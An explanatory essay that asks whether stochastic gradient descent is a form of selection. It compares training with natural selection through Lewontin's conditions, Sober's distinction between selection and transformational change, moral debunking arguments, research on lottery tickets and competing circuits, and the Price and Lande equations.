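# Whether Stochastic Gradient Descent Is a Form of Selection Among Variants

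## How gradient descent works and what selection means

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. It starts with one network and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until the network does well on the training data. Some writers describe this as a kind of selection, comparable to natural selection or to picking the best candidates from a pool. Others object that training alters a single network, without competing variants. The disagreement also matters for ethics. Philosophers have argued that human moral beliefs are suspect because natural selection shaped them, and developers now use training to give AI systems something like moral values.

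### Gradient descent

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and an adjustable bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The weights and biases, called parameters, determine the network's output for any input. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually begins with random values, which give useless outputs.

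To improve on those values, the trainer needs a measure of failure. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on given data, for example the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct answers. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases slightly. Where the slope is positive, raising the parameter makes the loss worse, so the parameter should go down. Where it is negative, the parameter should go up. Gradient descent applies this to all the parameters at once:

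new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number, chosen by the trainer, that sets the length of the step.

For example, consider a model with one parameter, w, whose loss is (w − 3)². The loss is zero when w is 3 and grows as w moves away from 3. Its slope is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the slope is −6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves w to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves w to 0.6 − 0.1 × (−4.8) = 1.08.

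| Step | w | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 2.36 | −3.07 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so w gets closer without reaching it, and after twenty steps w is about 2.97. The step must not be too long, because with a learning rate of 1, w would jump from 0 to 6 and back forever. The rule uses only the slope at the current value of w, so the computer never tries both 0.6 and some other number to compare them.

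Computing the loss on every example in a real training set before each step would take far too long. SGD instead estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, drawn at random for each step, which is why it is called "stochastic". Suppose the data consist of two numbers, 2 and 4, and the loss is the average squared distance between w and the data. This average is (w − 3)² + 1, which has the same slope as before, so a step that uses both numbers still moves w from 0 to 0.6. Now suppose each batch contains only one of the numbers. If the draw is 2, the slope at w = 0 is −4 and w moves to 0.4. If the draw is 4, the slope is −8 and w moves to 0.8. The two outcomes average 0.6, so the step is right on average, though each draw adds a random error. This noise also keeps w from settling, since even if w is exactly 3, the next draw moves it to 2.8 or 3.2.

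### The same problem solved by selection

A different procedure can find the same answer without any slopes. Begin again with w = 0, make ten copies, and add to each copy its own random number between −1 and 1. One such draw might give −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Compute the loss of all ten. The copy at −0.9 has a loss of 15.21 and the copy at 0.8 has a loss of 4.84, the lowest of the ten. Keep 0.8, delete the other nine, make ten altered copies of 0.8, and repeat. If the same random numbers happened to come up again, the next winner would stand at 1.6, with a loss of 1.96. (Close to 3, all ten copies may turn out worse than the number they came from, so a sensible version lets the parent compete as well.)

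Both procedures end near 3, and nobody could tell from the final number which one produced it. The copying procedure needs no slope, only a way to compute each candidate's loss, and in every round it creates nine candidates that it then discards. Gradient descent computes a direction from the current number and moves the number that way.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The copying procedure is selection in an obvious sense, but the dispute about SGD needs a more exact definition. The usual starting point is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more (heritability).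 While all three hold, the population will evolve. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin later reworded the third condition. His 1985 version, which Godfrey-Smith reproduces in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires offspring to resemble their parents in the traits themselves.

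The ten copies of w satisfy these conditions because they differ from one another, one leaves ten descendants while the rest leave none, and the descendants of 0.8 are closer to 0.8 than descendants of −0.9 would have been.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are broader than the popular picture of it. They do not require genes, because they specify no mechanism of inheritance. They do not require a struggle over scarce resources either. Two bacterial strains in an excess of broth undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions also do not require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1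 minutes to double in quantity and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mixture that began with equal amounts would contain about 35 mutant molecules for every original one after twenty minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

Lewontin's summary also leaves out randomness, which many people associate with natural selection. *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that selection can work on new variants that tend in some direction, even a useful one. So a process that produces its changes in a directed way can still be selection.

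Lewontin's three conditions do not guarantee change. If tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, the two effects can cancel and leave the average height unchanged. Lewontin's wording also includes differences in number of offspring that are due to luck, whereas most evolutionary theorists distinguish selection from drift, which is change through accidents of survival and reproduction. For a comparison with training, it is more useful to define selection causally, as some variants persisting or multiplying more than others because of their traits. Some writers also do not require reproduction, and whether SGD counts as selection depends partly on how far one agrees with them.

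### Selection and transformational change

A population can also change without any sorting. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a classroom in which every child reads at the same level. The school may have tested applicants and rejected those who didn't already read at that level, or it may have admitted everyone and had a teacher bring each child up to it. The reading scores are the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the children's histories. Only in the second case did the class keep the same children while each child's ability changed.

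The filtering explains which children are in the room, but not how any of them learned to read. Sober concluded from this that natural selection does not explain why a given organism has its adaptations when that same organism might have lacked them. *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson, 2015) describes this conclusion, which is much disputed.

The classroom example rests on a distinction Lewontin had drawn between two kinds of historical theory. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call a theory transformational if it holds that a collection changes because each member changes. Their example is the stars. Each star enters the main sequence, swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and burns out, and the evolution of the whole ensemble is the sum of these life histories. Lamarck's theory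 of evolution had the same form. In his account, giraffes' necks grew longer because each giraffe stretched its own neck and passed the result on. Darwin's theory is variational. Giraffes differ in neck length to begin with, some types persist while others disappear, and the population changes even if no individual giraffe does. Levins and Lewontin thought the evolution of living things was the only known historical process of the variational kind.

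Their account of transformation includes more than Sober's example needs. In the theories they have in mind, change unfolds from inside the individual through a fixed series of stages, and the outside world can do little except start or block it. That describes a star fairly well, but not a child with a teacher or a network whose parameters move in response to data. Only a narrower idea applies to training, which is that transformational change alters the same individual without one variant taking another's place.

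In the example of w, the copying procedure filters candidates, but gradient descent can be described in two ways. When w goes from 0 to 0.6, one could say that a single parameter has changed its value, much as a child changes when taught, or that the computer has replaced one candidate solution with a better one. Much of the argument over SGD is about whether the second description is literally true.

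### Debunking arguments

The distinction matters to moral philosophy because of debunking arguments, which try to show that a belief lacks justification because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Richard Joyce, a philosopher who has applied this reasoning to morality, imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A woman who holds this belief discovers that someone once slipped her the pill. Her belief is true, but the pill would have given it to her even if Napoleon had won, so she has no good grounds for it until she finds independent evidence. Joyce argues that evolution has put moral beliefs in a similar position, since making moral judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce and would have helped them even if the judgements had been false. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, likewise argues that natural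 selection favoured certain values because they promoted survival and reproduction, whether or not they were true.

Street aims this claim at realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She gives realists two options. They can say that the evolutionary influences on our values have no relation to those truths, in which case most of our value judgements are probably mistaken. Or they can say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, which Street rejects as bad science. The simpler explanation is that a creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. She concludes that realism is false and that antirealists, who think evaluative truth depends in some way on our attitudes, escape the dilemma.

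Street allows that culture and rational reflection have shaped human values alongside natural selection, and she offers her evolutionary account as speculation that is probably right in outline. She also accepts that selection can hardly have acted directly on the judgement that one ought to help those who help them, because differences in that judgement are probably not genetically heritable. She thinks selection acted on cruder tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young.

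The same question arises for an AI system. Developers commonly train a language model on a great deal of human writing and then on examples of good answers or ratings of answers. Suppose the finished model consistently condemns cruelty. Training produced this behavior by moving the model's parameters towards lower loss, and the update rule contains no term for moral truth. If the raters had preferred praise of cruelty, the same rule would have pushed the model the other way, much as a different pill would have produced the opposite belief about Waterloo. Someone persuaded by Joyce or Street might conclude that the model's values are no better justified than a belief that came from a pill. Someone else might answer that the raters know a fair amount about right and wrong, and that their knowledge reaches the model through the loss as a teacher's knowledge reaches a class. One could also object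 that an argument about natural selection doesn't apply to SGD because SGD is not selection.

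## Whether gradient descent meets the definitions of selection

Whether that last objection succeeds depends on the definition of selection. The usual definition is Lewontin's conditions, but some writers have proposed looser ones to apply the idea outside evolutionary biology. SGD fails the stricter definitions but meets the loosest, which also covers some processes that hardly anyone would call selection.

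### Definitions that require copying

Lewontin's conditions require a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring. An ordinary training run contains one network. If the network after each step counts as the offspring of the network before it, there is heritability of a sort, because the new parameters resemble the old ones. But every network has exactly one offspring, however well or badly it performs, so none is fitter than another. In the example with the loss (w − 3)², w = 0 has one successor, 0.6, and w = 2.9 has one successor, 2.92.

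In *A General Account of Selection* (2001), the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the psychologist Sigrid Glenn offered a wider definition, meant to cover natural selection, the immune system's response to foreign substances, and the way animals learn from rewards. They define selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, in which some things leave more copies than others because of how the interaction went. In the immune system, for example, cells make slightly different antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies bind to a foreign substance multiply.

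This definition doesn't mention genes or organisms, but it still requires some things to leave more copies than others, so the single lineage of networks fails it too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network on scores instead of correct answers, comes closer to meeting it. A language model typically writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a rater or a program scores them. The update then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The answers are real variants whose frequencies change because of their scores, much as a rat presses a lever more often after the lever has produced food. Someone who accepts that the rat's behaviour evolves by selection should probably say the same of the model's answers. However, the network that produces the answers is still a single thing that the update alters. Since all its answers depend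 on the same parameters, the update also changes its answers to questions it wasn't asked.

### Blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell had already proposed a definition that does not require a population in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). In his account, selection needs a way to produce variations, a consistent standard for choosing among them, and a way to preserve the chosen ones. A single animal meets all three requirements if it tries several ways out of a cage and remembers the one that worked.

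Campbell's "blind" is a weaker condition than "random". A systematic search that tries every option in order is also blind, because it uses no advance information about which option will work. But Campbell explicitly ruled out trials that use the direction of the previous trial's error to correct it. A gradient step fits this description well because it follows the slope of the loss.

SGD also lacks Campbell's selective retention, since the computer adopts every update without checking whether it helped. If an unlucky batch moves w from 3 to 2.8 and this raises the loss, the computer still continues from 2.8. A slightly different procedure would meet Campbell's definition with a single w. The computer would add a random number to w, compute the loss, and keep the new value only if the loss had fallen.

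Campbell anticipated processes that seem to correct their errors directly. He thought they must depend on some blind search, either at another level or in the past, because the knowledge that makes a shortcut possible has to come from somewhere. In SGD, that knowledge is the rules of calculus, which the computer uses to work out the slopes from the network's formula. Even if mathematicians found those rules by trial and error, that would make the discovery of gradient descent a case of selection, but it wouldn't settle whether running gradient descent is one too.

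### Arthur's cumulative selection

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) does not require populations or reproduction for selection, and he explicitly counts SGD as selection. He is mainly interested in biological cases such as Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that has spread from one root system for thousands of years and seems to adapt without being a population in the usual sense. The same problem arises for Gaia, the idea that life and its environment on Earth form a self-regulating system, because there is only one Earth and it does not reproduce.

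His definition concerns any system with features that can take different values. The values at a given moment make up the system's state. The system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

- **Variation:** the values of its features vary randomly over time.
- **Differential persistence:** some states last longer than others.
- **Memory:** the persistence of the current state is similar to that of recent states.

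The persistence of a state is the time it takes to change by some set amount, and an adaptation is a feature value that makes a state more persistent. A system soon varies out of a short-lived state but stays for a while in a long-lived one, so an observer will tend to find it in a long-lived state. Memory keeps the changes small enough for the system to build on earlier ones.

Arthur illustrates the power of keeping partial successes with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second until the right phrase appears should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes at most. This process uses a single lock and makes no copies of it. It also meets Campbell's definition, since each wheel tries letters blindly and keeps the right one.

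Arthur's application to SGD is short. The system is the network, its features are the parameters, and its state is their current values. The update rule, with its random batches, supplies variation. States far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while states close to it have small gradients and persist. In the example, a step that uses all the data moves w by 0.6 when w is 0, but by only 0.1 when w is 2.5. The small learning rate provides memory by keeping each state close to the one before. Arthur says he includes this case mostly to stimulate ideas, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory of training.

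There is a problem with using persistence as the measure of success. Gradients are also small on a plateau, where the loss is high but hardly changes with small movements of the parameters. A network on a plateau does its task badly and yet persists, so whatever keeps it there counts as an adaptation. The same thing happens in Arthur's treatment of natural selection. He considers finches of which a share p have long beaks, with a small advantage s over the rest. The time in which p changes by a small fixed amount is roughly proportional to

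1 / (s × p × (1 − p))

and he takes this to show that persistence is tied to fitness. But the expression has the same value for p = 0.01 as for p = 0.99. A population in which the better beak is very rare is as persistent as one in which it is nearly universal.

### Variation that the gradient aims

Arthur himself raises the objection that SGD's changes are not purely random, because the gradient biases them. He replies that selective breeding also controls the variation among offspring, yet still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. A reader of Lewontin might say that breeding differs from SGD in another way. The breeder chooses which dogs mate, but the puppies still differ in ways the breeder didn't plan, and the breeder then keeps only some of them.

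Selection has to sort variants even when the variation is directed. SGD has no such sorting step, and the gradient produces all of the improvement.

Another objection is that training doesn't need randomness. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the entire dataset, so its steps aren't random and it seems to fail the variation condition. A defender could answer that full-batch training works poorly in practice and that SGD works because of its randomness. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this belief on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the same type of network with batches of 128 images and with all 50,000 images at once, and measured its accuracy on images it hadn't trained on.

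| Training method | Passes over the data | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and gentler learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a penalty term and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
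| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty term discourages parameter settings at which individual blocks of the data still have large gradients. Earlier mathematical work found that small batches also push a network away from such settings, so the penalty imitates a systematic effect of SGD without its randomness. Plain noise did not have the same benefit. When Geiping and colleagues added random numbers to the full-batch gradient under the original settings, accuracy fell to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors instead raised it only to 79.25%.

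In all the runs in the table, the program still randomly flipped and cropped the images during training. The researchers also removed this source of chance by making ten altered versions of the dataset in advance and keeping them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Apart from rounding errors, full-batch training on these fixed images always produces the same final network from the same starting network.

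These experiments involved image classifiers on one small dataset, and full-batch training took far more computation than SGD, so the results don't show that noise is useless in training a large language model. But they make it hard to claim that a network's abilities come from random variation. If randomness is what makes SGD a selection process, then full-batch training involves no selection, yet it can produce networks that are about as good.

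### A bead in a bowl

Arthur could drop the word "randomly" from his definition, since he already allows biased variation. The definition would then cover more than it should, and it arguably does so as it stands. Consider a bead in a bowl of thick syrup that someone shakes lightly. In syrup, the bead's speed is proportional to the slope beneath it, so over a short interval it moves like this:

new position = old position − constant × slope + random push

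SGD has the same form, with batch noise in place of the shaking. Theorists often model SGD as this kind of motion, as Geiping and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work.

The bead meets all of Arthur's conditions. The shaking makes its position vary. It leaves positions high on the side sooner than positions near the bottom, so some positions persist longer than others. It also moves only a little at a time, so its current position persists about as long as its recent ones did. A bead that settles at the bottom of a bowl has therefore undergone cumulative selection.

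Arthur might accept this. One of his examples is Daisyworld, a model planet on which white daisies reflect sunlight and black daisies absorb it. The planet's reflectivity settles at a level that suits the daisies, and he counts it as cumulatively selected because levels far from that equilibrium don't last. He excludes a cylinder that sorts gravel by size through finer and finer meshes, because it generates no new variation. His definition therefore counts one bead rolling to the bottom of a bowl as cumulative selection, even though it excludes sorting many beads by size.

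The definition gives a similar result for Sober's classroom. An entrance test that rejects weak readers is a sieve, so it doesn't meet the definition, but a child whose reading changes quickly at first and then levels off near the standard might well meet it. The definition therefore doesn't match the distinction between selection and transformational change, since it can count the alteration of a single individual as cumulative selection. If SGD meets the definition, it follows that networks change more slowly where the slopes are shallow, but not that any variants competed. Requiring the process to try alternatives and reject some would exclude the bead, but it would also exclude SGD.

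### Evolution as the designer of a learner

Some AI researchers think that the comparison with natural selection puts SGD at the wrong level. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the forecast that AI systems will make a sudden leap in ability during training, as humans did during evolution. His argument depends on what each process changes. Evolution changed genomes, each of which built an animal that learned throughout its life and lost what it had learned when it died. Assuming a conservative two updates per second, Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Evolution then slightly changes the mix of genomes, and the next generation starts learning again almost from nothing, apart from what culture passes on.

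Developers don't train AI systems in this way. A gradient step changes the network that does the task, and the next step starts from the result, so learning accumulates in the network itself. Researchers have tried methods with an outer loop that adjusts an inner learner, but Pope notes that later work on one well-known method removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

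The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a related case in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021). He compares evolution to the people who write a learning algorithm, and training to the learning an individual brain does with that algorithm over a lifetime. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, describes reward in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) as a chisel that shapes the computations inside a network. The metaphor implies that training changes one network rather than choosing among finished ones.

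The strength of the comparison with learning depends partly on how much of the human mind is learned. Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that genes specify more of how the mind works. If they are right, evolution influenced thought more directly than Byrnes supposes, but it still did so by favouring some genomes over others, not by adjusting anyone's brain.

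Classifying SGD as learning rather than evolution doesn't settle whether it is selection. Campbell thought that much learning was selection, and Hull, Langman and Glenn made learning from rewards one of their three main examples of selection. The case against selection rests on the narrower fact that a gradient step computes a correction and applies it to the existing network without trying out alternatives.

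### Neighbouring parameter settings as variants

A defender of selection can reply that gradient descent does have alternatives to choose from, namely the parameter settings near the current one. A small change in the parameters changes the loss by roughly the sum of each parameter's change times its component of the gradient. Among all small changes of a given length, the one directly against the gradient gives the largest estimated decrease in loss. So one could say that each full-batch step picks the best of infinitely many neighbours. Arthur encourages this description by saying that selection implies only multiple options, as when someone picks a dish from a menu.

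But the computer never runs those neighbours, so none of them can do worse and disappear. They appear only in a description of the step, and the same description fits the bead, which also moves in the steepest direction open to it. If alternatives that never existed count as variants, the path of anything that rolls downhill is also a result of selection.

### Subnetworks as variants

Parts of the network are better candidates for the variants, because they exist. A large network contains an enormous number of subnetworks, each using only some of its connections. Training might work by favouring the subnetworks that happened to start with suitable weights.

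The best-known version of this idea is Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial random values. They trained the smaller network and repeated the cycle. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a version with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network did. A version with only 3.6% still performed about as well as the original. The starting values mattered, since the same 21% of connections with new random weights took 2.51 times as long to train and were half a percentage point less accurate than with their original ones. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks winning tickets.

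They also conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not tested this. Their experiments show that such subnetworks exist. However, SGD kept all the weights, and the researchers removed those outside the subnetwork after training. The weights in the subnetwork also moved further during training than the others did, which is not what one would expect if they had started close to their final values and SGD only had to select them.

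The lottery analogy fits larger networks less well. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports subnetworks that match the full network if the researchers reset the weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their original random values. The method therefore needed some training before it could find a ticket. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the evidence strongly suggests that winning tickets exist in many kinds of network. It also reports that researchers have made little progress towards a practical way to identify them in advance, and that Frankle himself no longer thinks people should research them.

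A network can learn by keeping and discarding fixed parts. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every connection a score and a random weight that never changed. Only the connections with the highest scores in each layer were used. Within a large random network, they found a subnetwork that classified photographs as well as a conventionally trained network with more parameters. They also proved that, if the loss is smooth enough, it falls on the current batch whenever one connection's score overtakes another's and it takes the other's place. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) contains a proof that pruning a random network is fundamentally as powerful as adjusting its weights.

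The connections in this method are variants, and a rule sorts them by admitting only those with the highest scores. SGD adjusts the scores, but in its usual directed steps. Without the scores and the admission rule, SGD would change the weights directly, as in ordinary training, and there would be no fixed variants to keep or discard.

### Competing circuits

Larger parts of a network can compete in a way that looks more like evolution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right as well after much more training. They explained this delayed success by competition between two kinds of circuit, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. One kind memorises the examples and the other has learned the general rule.

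The competition comes from weight decay, an addition to the loss that penalises large parameters:

total loss = error on the data + α × ½ × (overall size of the parameters)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of a general rule stays the same. Above some critical amount of data, the general rule is therefore cheaper. The network learns it more slowly, but once it has formed, training strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit.

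If this is right, a smaller dataset should reverse the outcome. Varma and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Once the networks had perfect accuracy on new examples, the researchers continued training on only part of the data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on new examples dropped sharply to almost zero. They expected that the two circuits might coexist near the critical size. Out of 200 runs with slightly different dataset sizes and random starts, at least 6 clearly settled at a middling accuracy.

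Biologists would recognise much of this competition, in which two rivals share a limited resource, the one that needs less of it grows at the other's expense, and a change in the environment can reverse the result. Varma and colleagues also built a simulation in which the comparison with biology is almost exact. It has two fixed tables of answers, one that follows the rule and one containing memorised answers, and gradient descent changes only the weight given to each table. These weights behave like the shares of two unchanging types in a population.

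The researchers acknowledge that real circuits are different because the network has to learn them. The generalising circuit develops gradually, long after the network has fitted its training data, so it isn't a finished variant available for selection from the start. The explanation also relies on weight decay, but grokking sometimes happens without it. The researchers suspect that gradient descent has another tendency with a similar effect.

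### Whether the competing parts stay fixed

Selection requires variants to keep their identity while their shares change. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happens to the parts of a network when one strategy replaces another. The network had two layers, each with eight attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the input to another. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a third that matched one of them, and the network had to give the third character's label.

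The network could do this either by finding the matching character in the input and copying the label beside it, or by recalling from training which label belonged to the character and copying that label from wherever it appeared in the input. To find out which strategy the network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that matches characters then gives the label now beside the matching character, while one that relies on recall gives the label it learned in training. Matching dominated early in training and recall later, and the two coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

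The heads in the second layer hardly changed during this transition. They had learned to find a label and copy it, which both strategies require. The heads in the first layer attended to the previous position in the input under the matching strategy, but under the recall strategy each position attended to itself. Singh and colleagues checked this by combining layers from different points in training. When they used the second layer from the end of training, the network still switched from matching to recall. When they fixed the first layer at its state from some point in the run, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

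The strategies also helped each other. When only matching could solve the task, the network got stuck on a plateau, but it quickly learned to match once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with recall. However, when recall had fully formed first, matching never appeared, even on data that would normally have produced it.

So the two strategies competed, but the parts that carried out the losing one remained. The same eight heads in the first layer carried out one strategy and then the other, because training rewrote them. In Sober's classroom, this would be the same child first sounding out words letter by letter and later recognising them at a glance.

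Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used a simple artificial task to track where a network might represent each feature of its input. They describe SGD as "structured selection" among these candidate locations. Some candidates converge to a final form and others drop out, mostly at neurons where many features compete for space. This is probably the closest that ordinary SGD comes to selection inside a network, since there are several candidates and some of them fail. But the successful candidates also have to change to converge, so selection and alteration happen together.

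### Choosing among whole models

Unlike the update rule, developers choose among complete networks. They save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and can keep whichever does best on held-out data. They can also repeat training with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the gradient doesn't adjust, and continue with the best result. Before a release they may test several candidates and reject some. Rejecting a checkpoint because it flatters its users is selection against flattery, whereas training the same network until it flatters less is alteration. When developers make several new versions from the best checkpoint, it also leaves more descendants than the other checkpoints.

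This kind of selection is real, but its contribution is limited. If ten independent traits each appear in half of all candidates, about one candidate in a thousand has all ten, so a developer would need to train around a thousand models to expect to find one. The gradient, by contrast, adjusts billions of parameters at every step. Large training runs are also too expensive to repeat many times. Pope cites OpenAI's statement in its report on GPT-4 (a large language model released in 2023) that extensive tuning was not feasible at that scale. The developers predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubted that all the tuning together had used as much computing as the final run.

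Selection may have had more influence on the recipes for training. Geiping and colleagues attribute the standard tricks for improving networks to millions of hours of experimentation with small batches, and they think this helps to explain why full-batch training does badly under standard settings. Recipes come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions, because they differ, researchers copy the successful ones more often, and new recipes resemble the ones they came from. A recipe is to a trained network roughly what a genome is to an adult animal. In this analogy, the counterpart of natural selection is the research community's selection of recipes, and SGD is part of each network's development.

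## Equations shared by gradient descent and natural selection

Lewontin's conditions and the looser definitions concern what a process does, such as whether it discards variants. Another argument for calling SGD a form of selection compares equations. Biologists describe the effect of selection on a population's average trait with an equation that can take the same form as the SGD update rule. Several researchers have proved versions of this match. Most of the proofs require very small steps, and many concern an average over individuals or training runs, so it isn't obvious what they imply about a single network.

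### The Price equation

George Price published the most general equation for selection in 1970. It gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, using each individual's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. If offspring are identical to their parents, each type's new share of the population is its old share times its relative fitness.

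Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 0, the other half has a value of 1, and the second half leaves three times as many offspring. The relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, so the new shares are 25% and 75%, and the average trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This increase of 0.25 is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is found by multiplying each individual's differences from the two averages and then averaging the products. Every product here is 0.25, because individuals with the value 0 are 0.5 below both averages and individuals with the value 1 are 0.5 above both.

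Offspring can also differ from their parents, so the full equation has another part:

change in average trait = covariance of relative fitness and trait + average of (relative fitness × change from parent to offspring)

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the Price equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, so the equation holds for any population, whatever causes the change. The covariance term measures sorting, and the other term measures alteration.

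Sober illustrates the difference with two schools. Suppose half of the applicants score 60 on a reading test and half score 80, for an average of 70. A school that rejects the weaker half raises the average to 80, and the covariance accounts for all ten points. A school that admits everyone and teaches each child enough to score ten points higher also raises the average to 80. Every child there has the same relative fitness, so the covariance is zero and alteration accounts for the whole change.

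A network in training is a population of one, so its relative fitness is always 1 and the covariance term in the Price equation is zero. When a gradient step moves w from 0 to 0.6, the entire change is therefore alteration, the equation's other term. Applied directly to SGD, the Price equation supports the view that SGD is not selection. A mathematical argument for the opposite view has to start with a population of more than one and show that it changes as a network does.

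### Lande's equation

A covariance also equals a variance multiplied by a slope. In the example with the values 0 and 1, the variance of the trait is 0.25 and relative fitness rises by 1 as the trait goes from 0 to 1, so the product is again 0.25. Selection can therefore change a trait only if individuals differ in it and the differences affect fitness. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls the variance the "fuel" on which selection acts.

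The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande worked out in the 1970s what the slope is when the trait has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

change in average trait = variance × slope of log mean fitness

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the population's mean fitness would rise if the whole bell curve shifted slightly to the right. This shift makes individuals above the average more common and those below it less common, in proportion to their distance from the average divided by the variance. Mean fitness therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by the variance. Taking the logarithm of mean fitness replaces fitness with relative fitness in this expression, and multiplying by the variance gives the covariance in the Price equation.

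To compare this with training, let each individual be a value of w and let its fitness be exp(−loss). Log fitness is then minus the loss. If the population is tightly clustered, the log of its mean fitness is almost the log fitness of its average member, so Lande's equation becomes the first of these lines, and the SGD rule is the other:

change in average w ≈ −variance × slope of the loss

change in w = −learning rate × slope of the loss

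The population's variance takes the place of the learning rate.

### How close the match is

The loss (w − 3)² shows how much the approximation matters. For a population that follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance V, averaging the fitness over the curve gives a slope of 6 / (1 + 2V). Selection moves the average to 6V / (1 + 2V) and reduces the variance to V / (1 + 2V). The table compares this with a gradient step from w = 0 that uses V as its learning rate.

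| Variance or learning rate | Average after selection | Variance after selection | w after a gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0588 | 0.0098 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.00599 | 0.000998 | 0.006 |

With a variance of 0.1, selection moves the average 17% less than the gradient step moves w. With a variance of 0.01, the gap is 2%, and it vanishes as the variance approaches zero. With a variance of 1, the gradient step overshoots the best value by 3 because it uses only the slope at the starting point. Selection depends on the fitness of individuals across the whole bell curve, and in this example it can't move the average past the best value, 3.

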